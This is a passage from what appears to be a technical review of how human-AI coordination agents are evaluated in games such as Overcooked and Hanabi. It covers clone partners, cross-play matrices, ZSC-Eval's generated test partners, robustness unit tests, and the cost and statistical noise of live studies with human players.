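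People also match the rigid agent half the time at first, but after k rounds they switch to its convention for good. The expected total is then

5k + 10(10 − k) = 100 − 5k

This exceeds 70 when k is below 6.

| Partner | Rigid agent | Flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 50 | 70 |
| People who switch after 2 rounds | 90 | 70 |
| People who switch after 4 rounds | 80 | 70 |
| People who switch after 6 rounds | 70 | 70 |
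| People who switch after 8 rounds | 60 | 70 |

The example assumes that both conventions earn the same number of points, that people never make mistakes after switching, and that the flexible agent gains nothing from people adapting to it. The last assumption matters most. If people's adaptation raised the flexible agent's score to 9 points per round, the rigid agent would win only if people switched after fewer than two rounds. But people don't all have to switch at the same time, because the rigid agent's average total depends only on the average of k. If 60% of them switch after two rounds and 40% never do, the rigid agent still averages 74 points in total.

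In a game of n rounds, the rigid agent wins when k, the number of rounds people need to switch, is below 0.6n. If people need four rounds, the rigid agent loses a six-round study by 40 points to 42 and wins a seven-round study by 50 to 49. Two live studies could therefore rank the same agents differently even if both were run correctly. Carroll and colleagues found that the advantage of the best response to a clone shrank with people but did not fully reverse.

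One response is to give the clone a memory. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that memory lets their Hanabi proxies adjust to a partner who uses different conventions, but it doesn't guarantee this. The proxies learned from players who shared the H-Group conventions and then trained with copies of themselves, so their training did little to reward learning an unfamiliar partner's conventions.

The proxies' results suggest that they adapt little, if at all. An ordinary self-play agent averaged only 10.16 points with the two-player proxies, which average 22.76 with copies of themselves. People might not do much better in a single game of Hanabi, which offers few chances to learn, but they probably would over a series of games. The proxies' memory covers only the current game, so a test of 1,000 games with one is in effect 1,000 first meetings. Carroll and colleagues also suggest explicitly modelling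 how people learn, which would target the missing adaptation more directly.

### An agent can exploit the clone

Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the score with the training partner, even if it would fail with a person. For example, stuck clones soon make a random move, so an agent trained with one could learn to hold its ground in a narrow passage because the clone may move out of the way. A person might just stand there. The tactic would also work with the test clone, which follows the same random-action rule.

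Training the development clone and the test clone on different recordings solves only part of the problem. It lowers an agent's score if the agent relies on chance patterns in one set of recordings, but not if it relies on quirks that both clones share. The remaining inflation in scores favours agents that trained with a clone over agents that did not, so it can change the ranking.

Liang and colleagues chose not to score agents trained with a clone in this way, writing that such methods "can easily exploit this metric". They evaluated those agents only with live players. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) similarly includes the best response to a clone only in its test with 40 people. The paper's own agent trains with simulated partners that do well with copies of themselves but badly with the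 agent. The clone test compares it only with other agents trained with simulated partners.

Leaving these agents out avoids an unfair comparison, but neither study then measures how unfair it would have been. A Hanabi experiment by Dizdarević and colleagues gives a hint. They trained one best response with a clone built from their small public dataset and another with a clone built from the full dataset. With the two-player proxies, the first averaged 19.41 points and the second 22.59, almost as much as the proxies average with their own copies. With three players, the averages were 11.89 and 18.80.

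Some of that gain is probably real, since a clone trained on 100,000 games should model people better than one trained on fewer than 2,000. But the proxies also began as clones trained on the larger dataset, so a higher score with them could come from learning more about people or from learning more about the proxies.

An agent that benefits from an unfair test with a clone may still play well with people, but its clone score shouldn't be used as evidence that it does. On Liang and colleagues' harder layout, the best response to a clone scored higher with live players than the standard FCP and MEP agents did.

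A research group can also overfit to a test clone without training an agent with it, by choosing the version that scores best with that clone. Suppose a group builds 20 versions of an agent that are all equally good with people, but their scores with the test clone have a standard deviation of 3 points. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the best version will score about 5.6 points above the average. Playing more games won't remove the advantage, because that version does play better with this clone.

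The Overcooked clones are public, which makes this kind of selection easy. Yu and colleagues, for example, compared training population sizes with the same clones they used in their main comparison of methods.

Dizdarević and colleagues try to prevent overfitting to the test partners in Hanabi by keeping their proxies private, along with all but 3,079 games of their data, which they released for training. A participant registers an experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the hidden proxies. This makes it hard to test 20 versions of an agent and pick the one with the best score. Participants can still train with clones of the players in the released games. Hiding the proxies also doesn't make them adapt or vary as human players do, because each proxy is still a fixed policy.

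Carroll and colleagues propose retraining the clone on games between people and the current agent, which addresses exploitation more directly. If an agent relies on its partner stepping aside, the new recordings will include people standing still, and the trick should stop working with the retrained clone.

Retraining helps less with adaptation if the clone still has no memory. Suppose people in the ten-round game switch after four rounds and so match the rigid agent in 80% of all rounds. A memoryless clone trained on those games would match it 80% of the time from the start. The clone would earn the correct total of 80 points over ten rounds, but over three rounds it would earn 24 points where people earn 15. With a new agent that rigidly follows the opposite convention, the clone would earn only 20 points over ten rounds, whereas people would adapt and earn 80.

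### One clone stands in for many players

A score with a single clone also barely reflects how well an agent copes with unusual players. Yu and colleagues compared recorded human games with games played by the 2019 clones, measuring a player's share of the onions put into pots and of the soups delivered. On all three layouts they examined, the clones' games covered only part of the range that people's games did. These measures are crude, so comparing finer habits would probably show a larger difference.

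In Counter Circuit, for example, a lack of variety can hide a difference between agents. In games with people, the HSP agent passed onions across the middle counter more often than agents trained by other methods. This skill can do little to raise the score when the partner seldom uses the counter. Yu and colleagues also wrote simple scripted partners, each with one strong preference. The table gives average scores with the ego agent in the first of the two starting positions.

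| Partner in Counter Circuit | MEP agent | HSP agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 108.8 | 107.4 |
| Script that puts onions on the middle counter | 112.1 | 149.3 |
| Script that puts dishes on the counters | 53.5 | 79.3 |
| Live players | 136.9 | 158.0 |

The clone scores are effectively tied, since they differ by less than the variation between training runs. With people, the HSP agent delivered about one more soup per game. Yu and colleagues slowed the agents to human speed for the live games, so the scores in the last row aren't comparable with the others, but the ranking of the agents is. The agents rank in the same order with both scripts as with live players.

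Scripted partners can also exaggerate differences between agents. In the Distant Tomato layout, onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward, but tomatoes take more walking and a mixed soup earns nothing. The FCP and MEP agents kept adding onions to pots that already held tomatoes. When paired with a script that only places tomatoes, they averaged 15.6 and 20.1 points, while the HSP agent averaged 277.9.

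With live players, this gap disappeared. In the first position, FCP averaged 351 points, MEP 342 and HSP 332, with standard deviations of about 60 to 80. Yu and colleagues note that people may adapt to the agent when told to score as high as possible, as these players were. The script exposed a real weakness, but it apparently lowered scores only slightly in these games. A test with varied partners still needs a realistic estimate of how common each kind of partner is.

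Wang and colleagues automate the search for varied partners. They train each candidate, along with a best response to it, on the ordinary game reward plus bonuses or penalties for a few events, such as picking up a dish. They then select partners whose best responses differ as much as possible. They compare best responses because two partners can act differently and still require the same behaviour from the ego agent.

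They also measure how close the ego agent's score comes to the best response's, so that partners with whom high scores are possible don't dominate the average. Suppose the best possible score is 300 with one partner and 60 with another. Agent A earns 270 and 12, and agent B earns 225 and 48. A has the higher average score, 141 against 136.5, but it reaches only 90% and 20% of the best possible scores, an average of 55%. B reaches 75% and 80%, an average of 77.5%. This measure favours agents that cope with every partner, which is a reasonable goal but differs from getting the highest average score with people.

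### An average can hide rare failures

Suppose one agent scores 200 in 99% of its games and zero in the rest, while another always scores 195. The first has the higher average, 198, but a designer might well prefer the second. Even with live players, there is a 55% chance that the failure never occurs in a study of 60 games, and a clone may never trigger it, however many games it plays.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, therefore borrowed unit testing from software engineering, where a programmer writes down unusual inputs and checks that the program handles each one correctly. In preliminary trials with live players, they had found it very hard to measure robustness without huge samples. They instead put agents directly into difficult situations of three kinds:

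- **State robustness:** The right response hardly depends on the partner. For example, there is a finished soup on the counter, and the agent should pick it up and deliver it.
- **Agent robustness:** The right response depends on how the partner behaves. For example, the partner insists on delivering a soup along a path that the agent is blocking, and the agent should move.
- **Agent robustness with memory:** The agent has to work out from earlier behaviour what kind of partner it has. For example, the partner stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's tasks.

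The suite covers ten such situations on four new layouts. Knott and colleagues kept only situations in which the right behaviour is obvious to a person. Each situation has several starting positions, because small, irrelevant changes can alter what a trained agent does. The score is the share of 50 attempts that succeed.

For comparison, they also calculated each agent's average score with 20 test partners. Ten were clones, and ten were hand-written planners with adjustable habits, such as how often they pause and how many tasks ahead they plan.

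None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. In one experiment, Knott and colleagues started each training game from a position in a recorded human game. The agents then passed notably more tests, but their average score stayed level if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with planners. A researcher who looked only at the average scores would have dropped this useful change.

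By contrast, agents that trained with ten clones and ten planners scored higher on average than agents that trained with 20 clones, but did about equally well on the tests. The whole improvement in average score came from a single layout. Knott and colleagues think the average rose because the test partners were also half clones and half planners. If so, this is another case of agents scoring higher because their test partners resemble their training partners.

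The researchers also ran the tests on the clones and planners themselves. For each layout, they used the best clone and the planner fitted most closely to human games.

| Partner model | State tests passed | Agent tests passed | Memory tests passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planners | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planners' average score was only 8% higher, but they passed almost four times as many of the state tests. A clone that fails four out of five of these tests is also a questionable partner for evaluating other agents. If an ego agent leaves objects in odd places, the clone may stop being useful where a person would carry on, which would lower the agent's score.

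These test results can't predict a team score, because they don't show how often each situation arises with people. The categories are also imperfect. A planner at its most capable settings passed 75% of the memory tests, although it keeps almost no record of the past. And a list of tests can include only failures that someone has thought of or seen. Knott and colleagues extended theirs by playing with trained agents and deliberately behaving oddly. Researchers can also turn any failure that later appears in live play into a test, then run it on every new agent without recruiting more people.

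## What do tests with other AI agents show?

AI partners need no recordings of people, so a researcher with enough computing time can produce hundreds of them. What a test with them shows depends on where the partners come from, and especially on how much they resemble the partners the ego agent trained with.

### Kinds of AI partner

The easiest partner to obtain is a copy of the ego agent, but self-play mainly shows whether an agent has learned the task.

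Cross-play usually pairs agents from training runs that differ only in the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the chance events in training. Held-out cross-play uses partners trained by other methods. In a version that Lucas and Allen proposed in 2022, those methods are all ordinary self-play methods that were not designed for play with strangers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports both the ordinary cross-play score and this held-out score, using 40 partners from four such methods for the latter, on the grounds that neither score is adequate alone.

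FCP also trains with early checkpoints, which are copies saved before the agents finish training, but these add little variety in style. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) note that the checkpoints in their FCP populations follow the same strategies as the finished agents and differ only in skill.

Teiletche and colleagues test Overcooked agents with four hand-written bots: one only fills pots, one fills pots and starts the cooking, one fetches a dish and serves, and one waits at the pot until it can serve. If an agent fails with one of these bots, it is easy to see which job the agent failed to take over. However, someone has to write new bots for every game. A few benchmarks supply their own bots. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, has three official bots for its mining game (a cooperator, a defector and a mixture of the two), and *Partially Observable Zero-shot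 coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports 100 games with each.

Partners that choose their actions at random mostly test whether the ego agent can do the whole job alone, so they are of little use in a layout like Forced Coordination, where no cook can serve a soup without help.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

Kang and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds and paired every resulting agent with every other. The scores form a matrix with one row per ego agent and one column per partner. The ten cells on the diagonal are self-play, and the other 90 are cross-play. These are the averages for four methods in Counter Circuit:

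| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 158 | 32 | 126 |
| FCP | 103 | 107 | 4 |
| MEP | 87 | 83 | 4 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 246 | 168 | 78 |

Agents trained with Independent PPO, a plain self-play method, deliver about eight soups when paired with a copy of themselves and fewer than two when paired with an agent trained from another random seed. Kang and colleagues' own method, State-Blocked Coordination, trains the ego agent partly with its own copies and partly with partners that lose points for going near certain states, which makes those partners find other ways to do the task.

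FCP scores 4 points higher in cross-play than in self-play, but this difference is noise because its self-play scores have a standard deviation of 43 points across seeds.

FCP's gap should be small anyway. An FCP agent trains with a fixed population of self-play agents and never with a copy of itself, so its own copy is about as unfamiliar as an FCP agent from another seed. The same is true of MEP. The gap therefore compares familiar partners with unfamiliar ones for independent PPO, but not for FCP or MEP.

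*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the gap between self-play and cross-play scores as the usual criterion for whether agents can coordinate with strangers. The gap is a poor way to choose between agents. An agent that never moves has a gap of zero, while State-Blocked Coordination has a gap about twenty times as large as MEP's but scores twice as much in cross-play.

How much scores drop from self-play to cross-play also depends on the layout. In Asymmetric Advantages, independent PPO averages 500 in self-play and 499 in cross-play, because each cook can make soup without the other. In Coordination Ring, its average falls from 287 to 41.

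The whole matrix is useful alongside the average because methods with the same average can have different patterns of scores. Suppose six of ten agents circle a kitchen clockwise and four circle anticlockwise, and a pair scores 200 if both go the same way and 0 otherwise. Of the 90 cross-play cells, 42 contain a matching pair, so the average is 93. A method whose agents score 93 with every partner has the same average, but its matrix is uniform instead of split into blocks of 200s and zeros.

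### What a small gap says about people

If cross-play scores are high and close to self-play scores, the agents probably don't rely on habits that arose by accident in a single run. They may still rely on habits that every run shares, because all the runs use the same code, network design and reward.

A game from Teiletche and colleagues shows how this can happen. Two agents score only if they go to the same landmark, and all four landmarks are equally good. The researchers trained five groups of four self-play agents. In one group, each agent favoured a different landmark, so cross-play within that group would score close to zero if the agents stuck to their favourites. In another group, all four favoured the western landmark. They would score very well in cross-play but would be no better prepared for a person who goes to the northern landmark.

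A group covers only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, close to the 2.7 that four agents choosing at random would cover. Chance is therefore enough to explain the result, which Teiletche and colleagues describe as self-play collapsing onto a few conventions. For the same reason, cross-play with only four seeds can produce almost any result in a game like this.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* proposes a stricter test that pairs agents from different implementations of the same algorithm. This should expose agents that coordinate only because they share an implementation detail. But the partners all still come from one algorithm, and none of them pauses to think, presses the wrong key or changes its approach after a bad round, as a human player might.

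A large gap is more informative than a small one. An agent that fails with a partner from another run of the same method has failed with a partner that can do the task. That is good reason to expect it to have trouble with people, although people may adapt to it in ways that the other agent did not.

### When test partners resemble training partners

The main flaw of tests with AI partners is that a new partner may still be the same type as the agent's training partners. FCP trains with agents from ordinary self-play, so a test set of self-play agents from new seeds favours it over methods that train with other kinds of partner. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a mixed test set, where FCP did especially well with the partners trained by independent PPO.

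Changing the seed often changes behaviour very little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who built ZSC-Eval, found that MEP populations learned similar behaviour even when they differed in seed, training settings and network design. MEP explicitly rewards variety, but Zhang and colleagues found two nearly identical agents in an MEP population of eight for Forced Coordination. The divergence between the two agents' action probabilities was 0.005, where 0 means no difference. Zhang and colleagues trained their own agent with six self-play agents and held back two more for testing, which were new to the agent but came from the same training procedure.

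Leaving out familiar partners creates another problem, because each method is then tested with a slightly different set. In Kang and colleagues' held-out test, each method's average excludes partners trained with that method. Suppose three methods produce equally good ego agents but differ in how good their agents are as partners. Every ego agent scores 150 with partners from X, 50 with partners from Y and 100 with partners from Z. Without its own partners, X averages 75 and Y averages 125, a difference due entirely to which partners were excluded. Kang and colleagues' method came first in this test. If its agents are also unusually good partners, the test understates its lead.

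Researchers can also change how the partners are generated and check which agents perform worse. Simmons and colleagues report that agents from population-based training and FCP did, while agents trained with partners based on the limits of human perception and movement did not.

The PopGen results show how much a handful of test partners can affect an evaluation. In PopGen, a language model writes training partners as short programs, each with its own role, such as putting onions into pots. The table compares the ego agent trained with these partners to one trained by CoMeDi, a method that builds a population of partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with one another. In this version of Overcooked, players earn points for each step of making a soup.

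| Hand-written test partner | PopGen agent | CoMeDi agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only fills pots | 36 | 11 |
| Fills pots and starts cooking | 341 | 81 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 |
| Average | 121 | 86 |

The PopGen agent leads only because of the second bot. Without that bot, CoMeDi leads by an average of 88 to 47. However, the last two bots are so alike that one could reasonably count them as a single partner, which would put PopGen ahead by 143 to 73. The scores alone are not enough to decide which set of bots is the right one.

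The test bots may also favour PopGen. Teiletche and colleagues never showed the bots' descriptions to the language model, which rules out direct copying. But PopGen's training partners and the test bots are all scripted specialists, while the competing methods trained with neural networks that had no such roles. Some of those networks also performed poorly at cooking. For all 20 self-play agents in the baseline populations, serving soup made up 0% of the recorded cooking steps, to the nearest per cent.

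### How ZSC-Eval makes its partners

ZSC-Eval replaces the hand-picked test set with a procedure. It starts by giving each candidate partner a reward of its own:

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Here r is the ordinary game reward, φⱼ is 1 if event j has just happened and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the bonus or penalty for that event. The program draws each event's weight from a short list, such as −20, 0 or 10 for taking an onion from the dispenser and −0.1, 0 or 0.1 for standing still. At most three events have a nonzero weight, which rules out very strange combinations. A partner that loses 20 points for taking a dish and gains 10 for putting an ingredient in a pot will probably fill pots and leave the serving to others. The ordinary reward stays in the sum, sometimes at a tenth of its usual weight, to discourage sabotage.

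The candidate's best response trains alongside it but receives only the ordinary reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues discard any candidate that can't complete a single delivery with its best response. They generated up to 194 candidates per layout.

Many of these candidates require nearly the same teamwork, so the third step selects a varied subset. For each best response, the program counts how often each event happens in its games and stores the counts as a vector θ. The similarity of two best responses is the dot product θᵢ · θⱼ, and the variety of a set is the determinant of the matrix of these similarities. For two vectors of length one with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 if the best responses behave identically, 0.75 if c is 0.5, and 1 if they have nothing in common. The program draws many random subsets, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best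 one it finds.

Finally, Wang, Zhang and colleagues add earlier checkpoints of the selected partners. They choose checkpoints that score about half as much as the finished partner when paired with the best response. An Overcooked agent plays 50 games with each of 20 partners (30 in the two asymmetric layouts, where the cooks work in separate areas).

### Dividing by the best response

The last step divides the ego agent's score with each partner by the best response's score. Two partners whose best responses score 200 and 40 show how this changes each partner's weight in the average:

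| | With partner 1 (best response 200) | With partner 2 (best response 40) | Mean score | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 150 (0.75) | 10 (0.25) | 80 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 130 (0.65) | 28 (0.70) | 79 | 0.675 |

One more soup, worth 20 points, raises the ratio by 0.1 with partner 1 and by 0.5 with partner 2. A point scored with partner 2, the weaker partner, therefore counts five times as much, which is enough to put B ahead.

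The ratio can show weaknesses that are hard to see in raw scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues split their test partners into a more skilled and a less skilled half, and found that agents were further from the best response when paired with the more skilled half. Raw scores could easily suggest the opposite, because skilled partners deliver more soup whatever the ego agent does.

The denominator is an estimate, since reinforcement learning may not find the true best response. If it doesn't, an ego agent can score above 1. Wang, Nativi and colleagues use a similar ratio and raise a partner's upper bound whenever an agent in the evaluation exceeds it. This keeps ratios at or below 1 but makes them depend on which other agents are evaluated. If a new agent earned 56 points with partner 2 in the example, B's mean ratio would drop from 0.675 to 0.575 even though B's play had not changed.

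The way scores are averaged also matters. ZSC-Eval reports the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the ratios. It is steadier than an ordinary mean, but an agent can fail completely with a few of its 20 partners without changing it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend also publishing the spread of the middle half, which leaves out the same failures. Seeing those failures requires worst-case scores, which Teiletche and colleagues report. In Overcooked, their self-play and FCP agents scored zero with their worst partner in every run.

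### The choice of events

ZSC-Eval uses its list of events both to create the partners and to decide which of them are different, so the selection can't detect differences that the list doesn't cover. For example, a best response that circles Coordination Ring clockwise and one that circles it anticlockwise would collide constantly, but they can have identical counts of onions, dishes and soups. The list also has no event for blocking the partner's way or for reacting late.

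Some events on the list, such as putting an onion, a dish or a soup on a counter, always have a weight of zero. The program counts these placements when comparing best responses, but never directly rewards a partner for them. Some partners still use the counters because other rewards sometimes make it worthwhile, but the program is unlikely to produce one that leaves plates around for no reason. People do leave plates around like this, and it was enough to make some of Carroll and colleagues' agents get stuck.

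The number of events on the list also limits the size of the test set. If a set has more partners than the list has events, its determinant is always zero, so the procedure can't distinguish good sets of that size from bad ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing events takes care and a thorough knowledge of the game, and that event-based rewards may not capture every kind of partner an agent will meet. A deeper limitation is that all the partners are trained to maximise a reward. It is much harder to write a reward that produces a player who forgets the soup than one that produces a player who avoids fetching dishes.

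The procedure doesn't remove the resemblance problem either. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out, HSP trains its ego agents with partners made in much the same way, and part of ZSC-Eval's code comes from HSP. HSP ranked first in 13 of 27 comparisons across nine layouts and three population sizes, while the runner-up, MEP, ranked first in eight. HSP may be the best method, but this test was likely to suit it. HSP did not lead in a three-player football game with partners from the same procedure, where it averaged 0.80 and a rival called TrajeDi averaged 0.81. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also checked their rankings against live players, but in only two Overcooked layouts.

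### Test sets since 2025

Several recent papers reuse ZSC-Eval's partners or build similar ones. *CooT* follows ZSC-Eval's whole procedure and publishes the best response's score with every partner, so readers can convert ratios back into points. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* reports results with 12 partners per layout, selected from 24 or 60 candidates. The ego agent plays five games with each partner in each of the two roles, for a total of 120 games per layout. Swapping roles matters when the two players see different things or start in different places, because an agent may have learned only one role.

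Wang, Nativi and colleagues use 9 to 13 test partners for each task, drawn from independent PPO, hand-written bots and BRDiv, which trains partners to do well with their own best response and badly with everyone else's. Counter Circuit has 11 partners: three that always walk anticlockwise, three that learned to pass onions across the counter, and five bots. Two of the bots put whatever they are holding on a nearby counter with a probability of 0.9. The upper bounds on the score range from 90 points with a bot that only plates and serves soup to 213 with one of the anticlockwise walkers, so the stronger partners would dominate a plain average of scores.

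To check for variety, Wang, Nativi and colleagues paired each test partner with its own best response and with every other partner's. The scores form a matrix like a cross-play matrix, but here a large gap between the diagonal and off-diagonal scores is a good sign. It means that a response that suits one partner fails with others, so no single convention can do well on the whole test. The team removed candidates for which this gap was small.

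This selection excludes partners who get along with almost anyone, because they add nothing to the gap, but many people may be like that. BRDiv partners raise the opposite concern, since their training rewards them for doing badly with the wrong teammate. Wang, Nativi and colleagues tuned that reward to stop the partners from becoming too hostile. The finished set is a demanding test of flexibility, but there is no reason to expect its mix of partners to match the mix among people.

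Partners written as programs could make such test sets easier to inspect, if the programs behave as described. Teiletche and colleagues had a model that reads images and text judge whether recorded games matched the intended behaviour. It judged that 66% of games matched for PopGen's programs, compared with 43% for agents trained on reward functions that a language model had written from the same descriptions. In one foraging game, only 13% matched for the reward-trained agents. ZSC-Eval's rewards are simpler and may work better, but a test partner rewarded for a behaviour doesn't necessarily show it. It is worth watching a few games to check that a partner meant to refuse to fetch dishes, for example, does refuse before concluding that an agent can't work with such a partner.

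## What does a study with live players cost, and how noisy is it?

Paying the players is one of the smaller costs of a live study. Zhang and colleagues tested six agents with 73 people and paid each person $11, or about $800 in total before fees. Everyone played six games, so a game cost less than $2. The bigger obstacles are the preparation and the noise in the scores. The noise can hide a difference between two good agents even after several hundred games.

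### Recruitment, time and pay

Many researchers recruit through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the paper that introduced CoMeDi, recruited 25 players there. Others run their studies in person, as *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) did for 28 of its 30 participants. The other two controlled the study's laptop remotely. The table compares these studies with the original 2019 Overcooked study and five later ones.

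| Study | People | Design | Time and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Overcooked study | 60, Amazon Mechanical Turk | One of three agents each; five games | – |
| Li and colleagues | 130 students | Two of five agents each; ten one-minute games | 15–20 minutes; 50 yuan plus bonuses |
| *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* | 25, Prolific | All four agents; 16 rounds of 40 seconds | About 11 minutes of play |
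| *CooT* | 36 | All four agents; 32 rounds, eight in a row with each | About 30 minutes |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40, Prolific | All six agents; six rounds | – |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | All seven agents on five layouts; 35 one-minute games | 35 minutes of play |
| *Beyond Partner Diversity* | 30, mostly in person | Three agents on three layouts; nine games | $10 gift card |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73, Prolific | All six agents on one layout; six games | Median 34 minutes; $11 |

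Li and colleagues' basic payments to 130 students come to 6,500 yuan. Each student could also earn 5 yuan for every layout where they reached a target score, adding at most 3,250 yuan in total.

Participants spend much of their paid time not playing. In *CooT*'s study, 1,600 timesteps took about 5.3 minutes, or five timesteps per second. At that speed, Zhang and colleagues' six games of 200 timesteps would last four minutes in total, out of a median session of 34. The rest went on a tutorial, questionnaires after every game and other parts of the online study. An extra game is cheap once a person has learned the controls, but each new person has to be paid to go through the whole introduction. This tempts researchers to collect more games from fewer people. *PECAN* (2023) had each participant play 40 one-minute rounds. Extra games from the same person add less information than their number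 suggests, because one person's games resemble each other.

### Costs other than money

Before recruiting anyone, researchers at most universities need approval from an ethics committee. They also have to write a consent form, instructions and a tutorial.

Researchers also need software that lets a person play with a trained agent in real time. Li and colleagues built a platform in which the player's browser draws the kitchen and reads the keyboard. At every frame, the browser sends the state of the game to a server, which works out the agent's action, updates the kitchen and sends back the new state. A database records the games. They published the platform so that others could change the agents and questionnaires by editing configuration files. Research groups still do much of this work themselves. Kang and colleagues wrote their own browser interface, and *CooT* had to modify an existing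 one so that people could stay with the same agent for several rounds. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* ran its agents inside the player's browser, so they did not have to wait for a server.

Scheduling becomes a problem when a study needs two people at once or the same person twice. *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (Chang, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether people can practise teamwork with an AI agent before joining a human partner. Its version of Overcooked has a waiter, who recommends dishes, and a chef, who cooks them. Fourteen people first played ten games each to become experienced chefs, then had to return on another day to play with new waiters.

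Chang and colleagues wanted to test each waiter with both a familiar and an unfamiliar style of chef. With 14 individual chefs, there are 182 ways to choose one for practice and a different one for the test. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the recorded games into three styles, which leaves nine combinations of practice style and test style. Thirteen of the 14 chefs played at least half of their games in a single style. This gives only limited support for the grouping, because ten games sorted at random into three equally common styles would meet the same standard about 63% of the time. Still, grouping people by style is a practical way to cover different kinds of player without testing every pair.

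Live studies are also slow to repeat. After the 2019 study, the researchers found better training settings and updated the results for games with clones, but did not rerun the games with people. The published clone scores and human scores therefore come from slightly different agents.

Nobody can repeat a live study exactly, because the original players have already played with the agents. A group that wants to add another agent a year later has to recruit new players, who may differ in skill from the earlier ones. To make a fair comparison, it should also retest some of the old agents with the new players.

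### Which games count?

Researchers also have to decide which games to keep, because some people don't play as intended. In the 2019 study, many players made no real attempt to cook. They watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail, since they knew their partner was an AI. The researchers removed 41 games in all, some because the player did nothing or the game ended early.

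With the uncooperative games excluded, the best response to a clone outscored the self-play agent with a p-value of 0.01. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good.) When the researchers included those games, the p-value rose to 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Removing games can introduce bias if the agent influenced the behaviour that got them removed. A player may give up and start annoying an agent that keeps blocking the way, and dropping that game removes evidence against the agent. Li and colleagues recruited 148 students and excluded 18, some for leaving answers blank and others for giving zero on every question. Giving all zeros may mean that the student wasn't paying attention, or that both agents were very bad. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) excluded three of 71 participants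 after two of the researchers independently checked the data and watched recordings for passive play.

Keeping all the games is also a problem, because games with players who aren't trying add noise and give little evidence of how an agent would do with a willing partner. It is better to set the exclusion rules before the study and screen people in the tutorial, before they meet any agent. Publishing the result with and without the exclusions, as the 2019 study did, shows readers how much the exclusions change it.

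### Where the variation comes from

The score in a live game is roughly a sum of separate effects:

score = overall average + agent + training seed + person + fit + order + layout + chance

Researchers compare training methods to measure the agent effect, which is how much better or worse one method's agents do on average. Anything else that affects the results is a potential source of error.

Agents trained by the same method from different random seeds can differ widely. In Kang et al.'s self-play tests, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 1 point for independent PPO in Asymmetric Advantages to 64 points for Liang et al.'s generative method in Coordination Ring. A study that uses one trained agent per method can therefore show that one agent is better than another, but not that its method is. For this reason, Kang et al. and Chaudhary et al. drew agents from five seeds per method,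 and Zhang et al. from eight.

Recruiting more people doesn't reduce this error. Suppose that agents' average scores with people have a standard deviation of 40 points across seeds. The mean over five seeds has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of 40/√5, about 18 points. The standard error of the difference between two methods is about 25 points. Even with unlimited players, one method would have to lead by about 50 points, or two and a half soups, for the difference to be statistically significant. With eight seeds, it would still have to lead by about 39 points.

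Players differ in skill and experience, and a strong player raises the score with almost any agent. Of Li and colleagues' 130 students, 70 had never played the commercial Overcooked game, 28 had played it but did not think they were good at it, 25 called themselves intermediate and seven called themselves experts. Zhang and colleagues' players were between 19 and 72 years old.

Fit is the part of the score that depends on the particular pairing of person and agent. In Coordination Ring, Li and colleagues noticed that the MEP agent always went anticlockwise. This suits a person who spots the pattern quickly, but not one who keeps trying to go the other way. In *CooT*'s study, one participant wrote that the CooT agent was the best to work with, while another wrote that it always wanted its own way and wouldn't move aside.

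The order in which participants meet the agents matters because people improve with practice and eventually get tired. If every participant met agent A first and agent B last, B would benefit from the practice people had gained. Kang and colleagues used counterbalancing, in which each agent appears about equally often at each point in the session. Zhang and colleagues randomised the order separately for each person, which achieves the same balance only on average. Li and colleagues varied the order of the agents but always started with Cramped Room and finished with Counter Circuit, so the effects of practice and layout cannot be separated. They therefore did not compare scores across layouts.

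Scores differ so much between layouts that pooling raw scores would let the high-scoring layouts dominate. Kang and colleagues divided each score by the self-play score of independent PPO on the same layout, which is 500 in Asymmetric Advantages and 158 in Counter Circuit. This is a reasonable choice, but it gives a soup in Counter Circuit about three times the weight, since one extra soup adds 0.13 to an agent's result there and 0.04 in Asymmetric Advantages.

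The remaining variation comes from chance, such as a slip of the finger or two cooks reaching for the same pot. Chance matters more in short games because each soup adds 20 points to a low score. The four agents in *CooT*'s live study averaged between 40.5 and 63.5 points in games of 200 timesteps, so a typical game had only two or three deliveries, and one soup finished a second too late could cut the score by a third. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games of 2,400 timesteps, partly to reduce this randomness. If chance events in different minutes are independent, making a game four times as long halves their effect on the score per minute, but it doesn't reduce the variation caused by differences between people.

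### People, not games, are the unit of analysis

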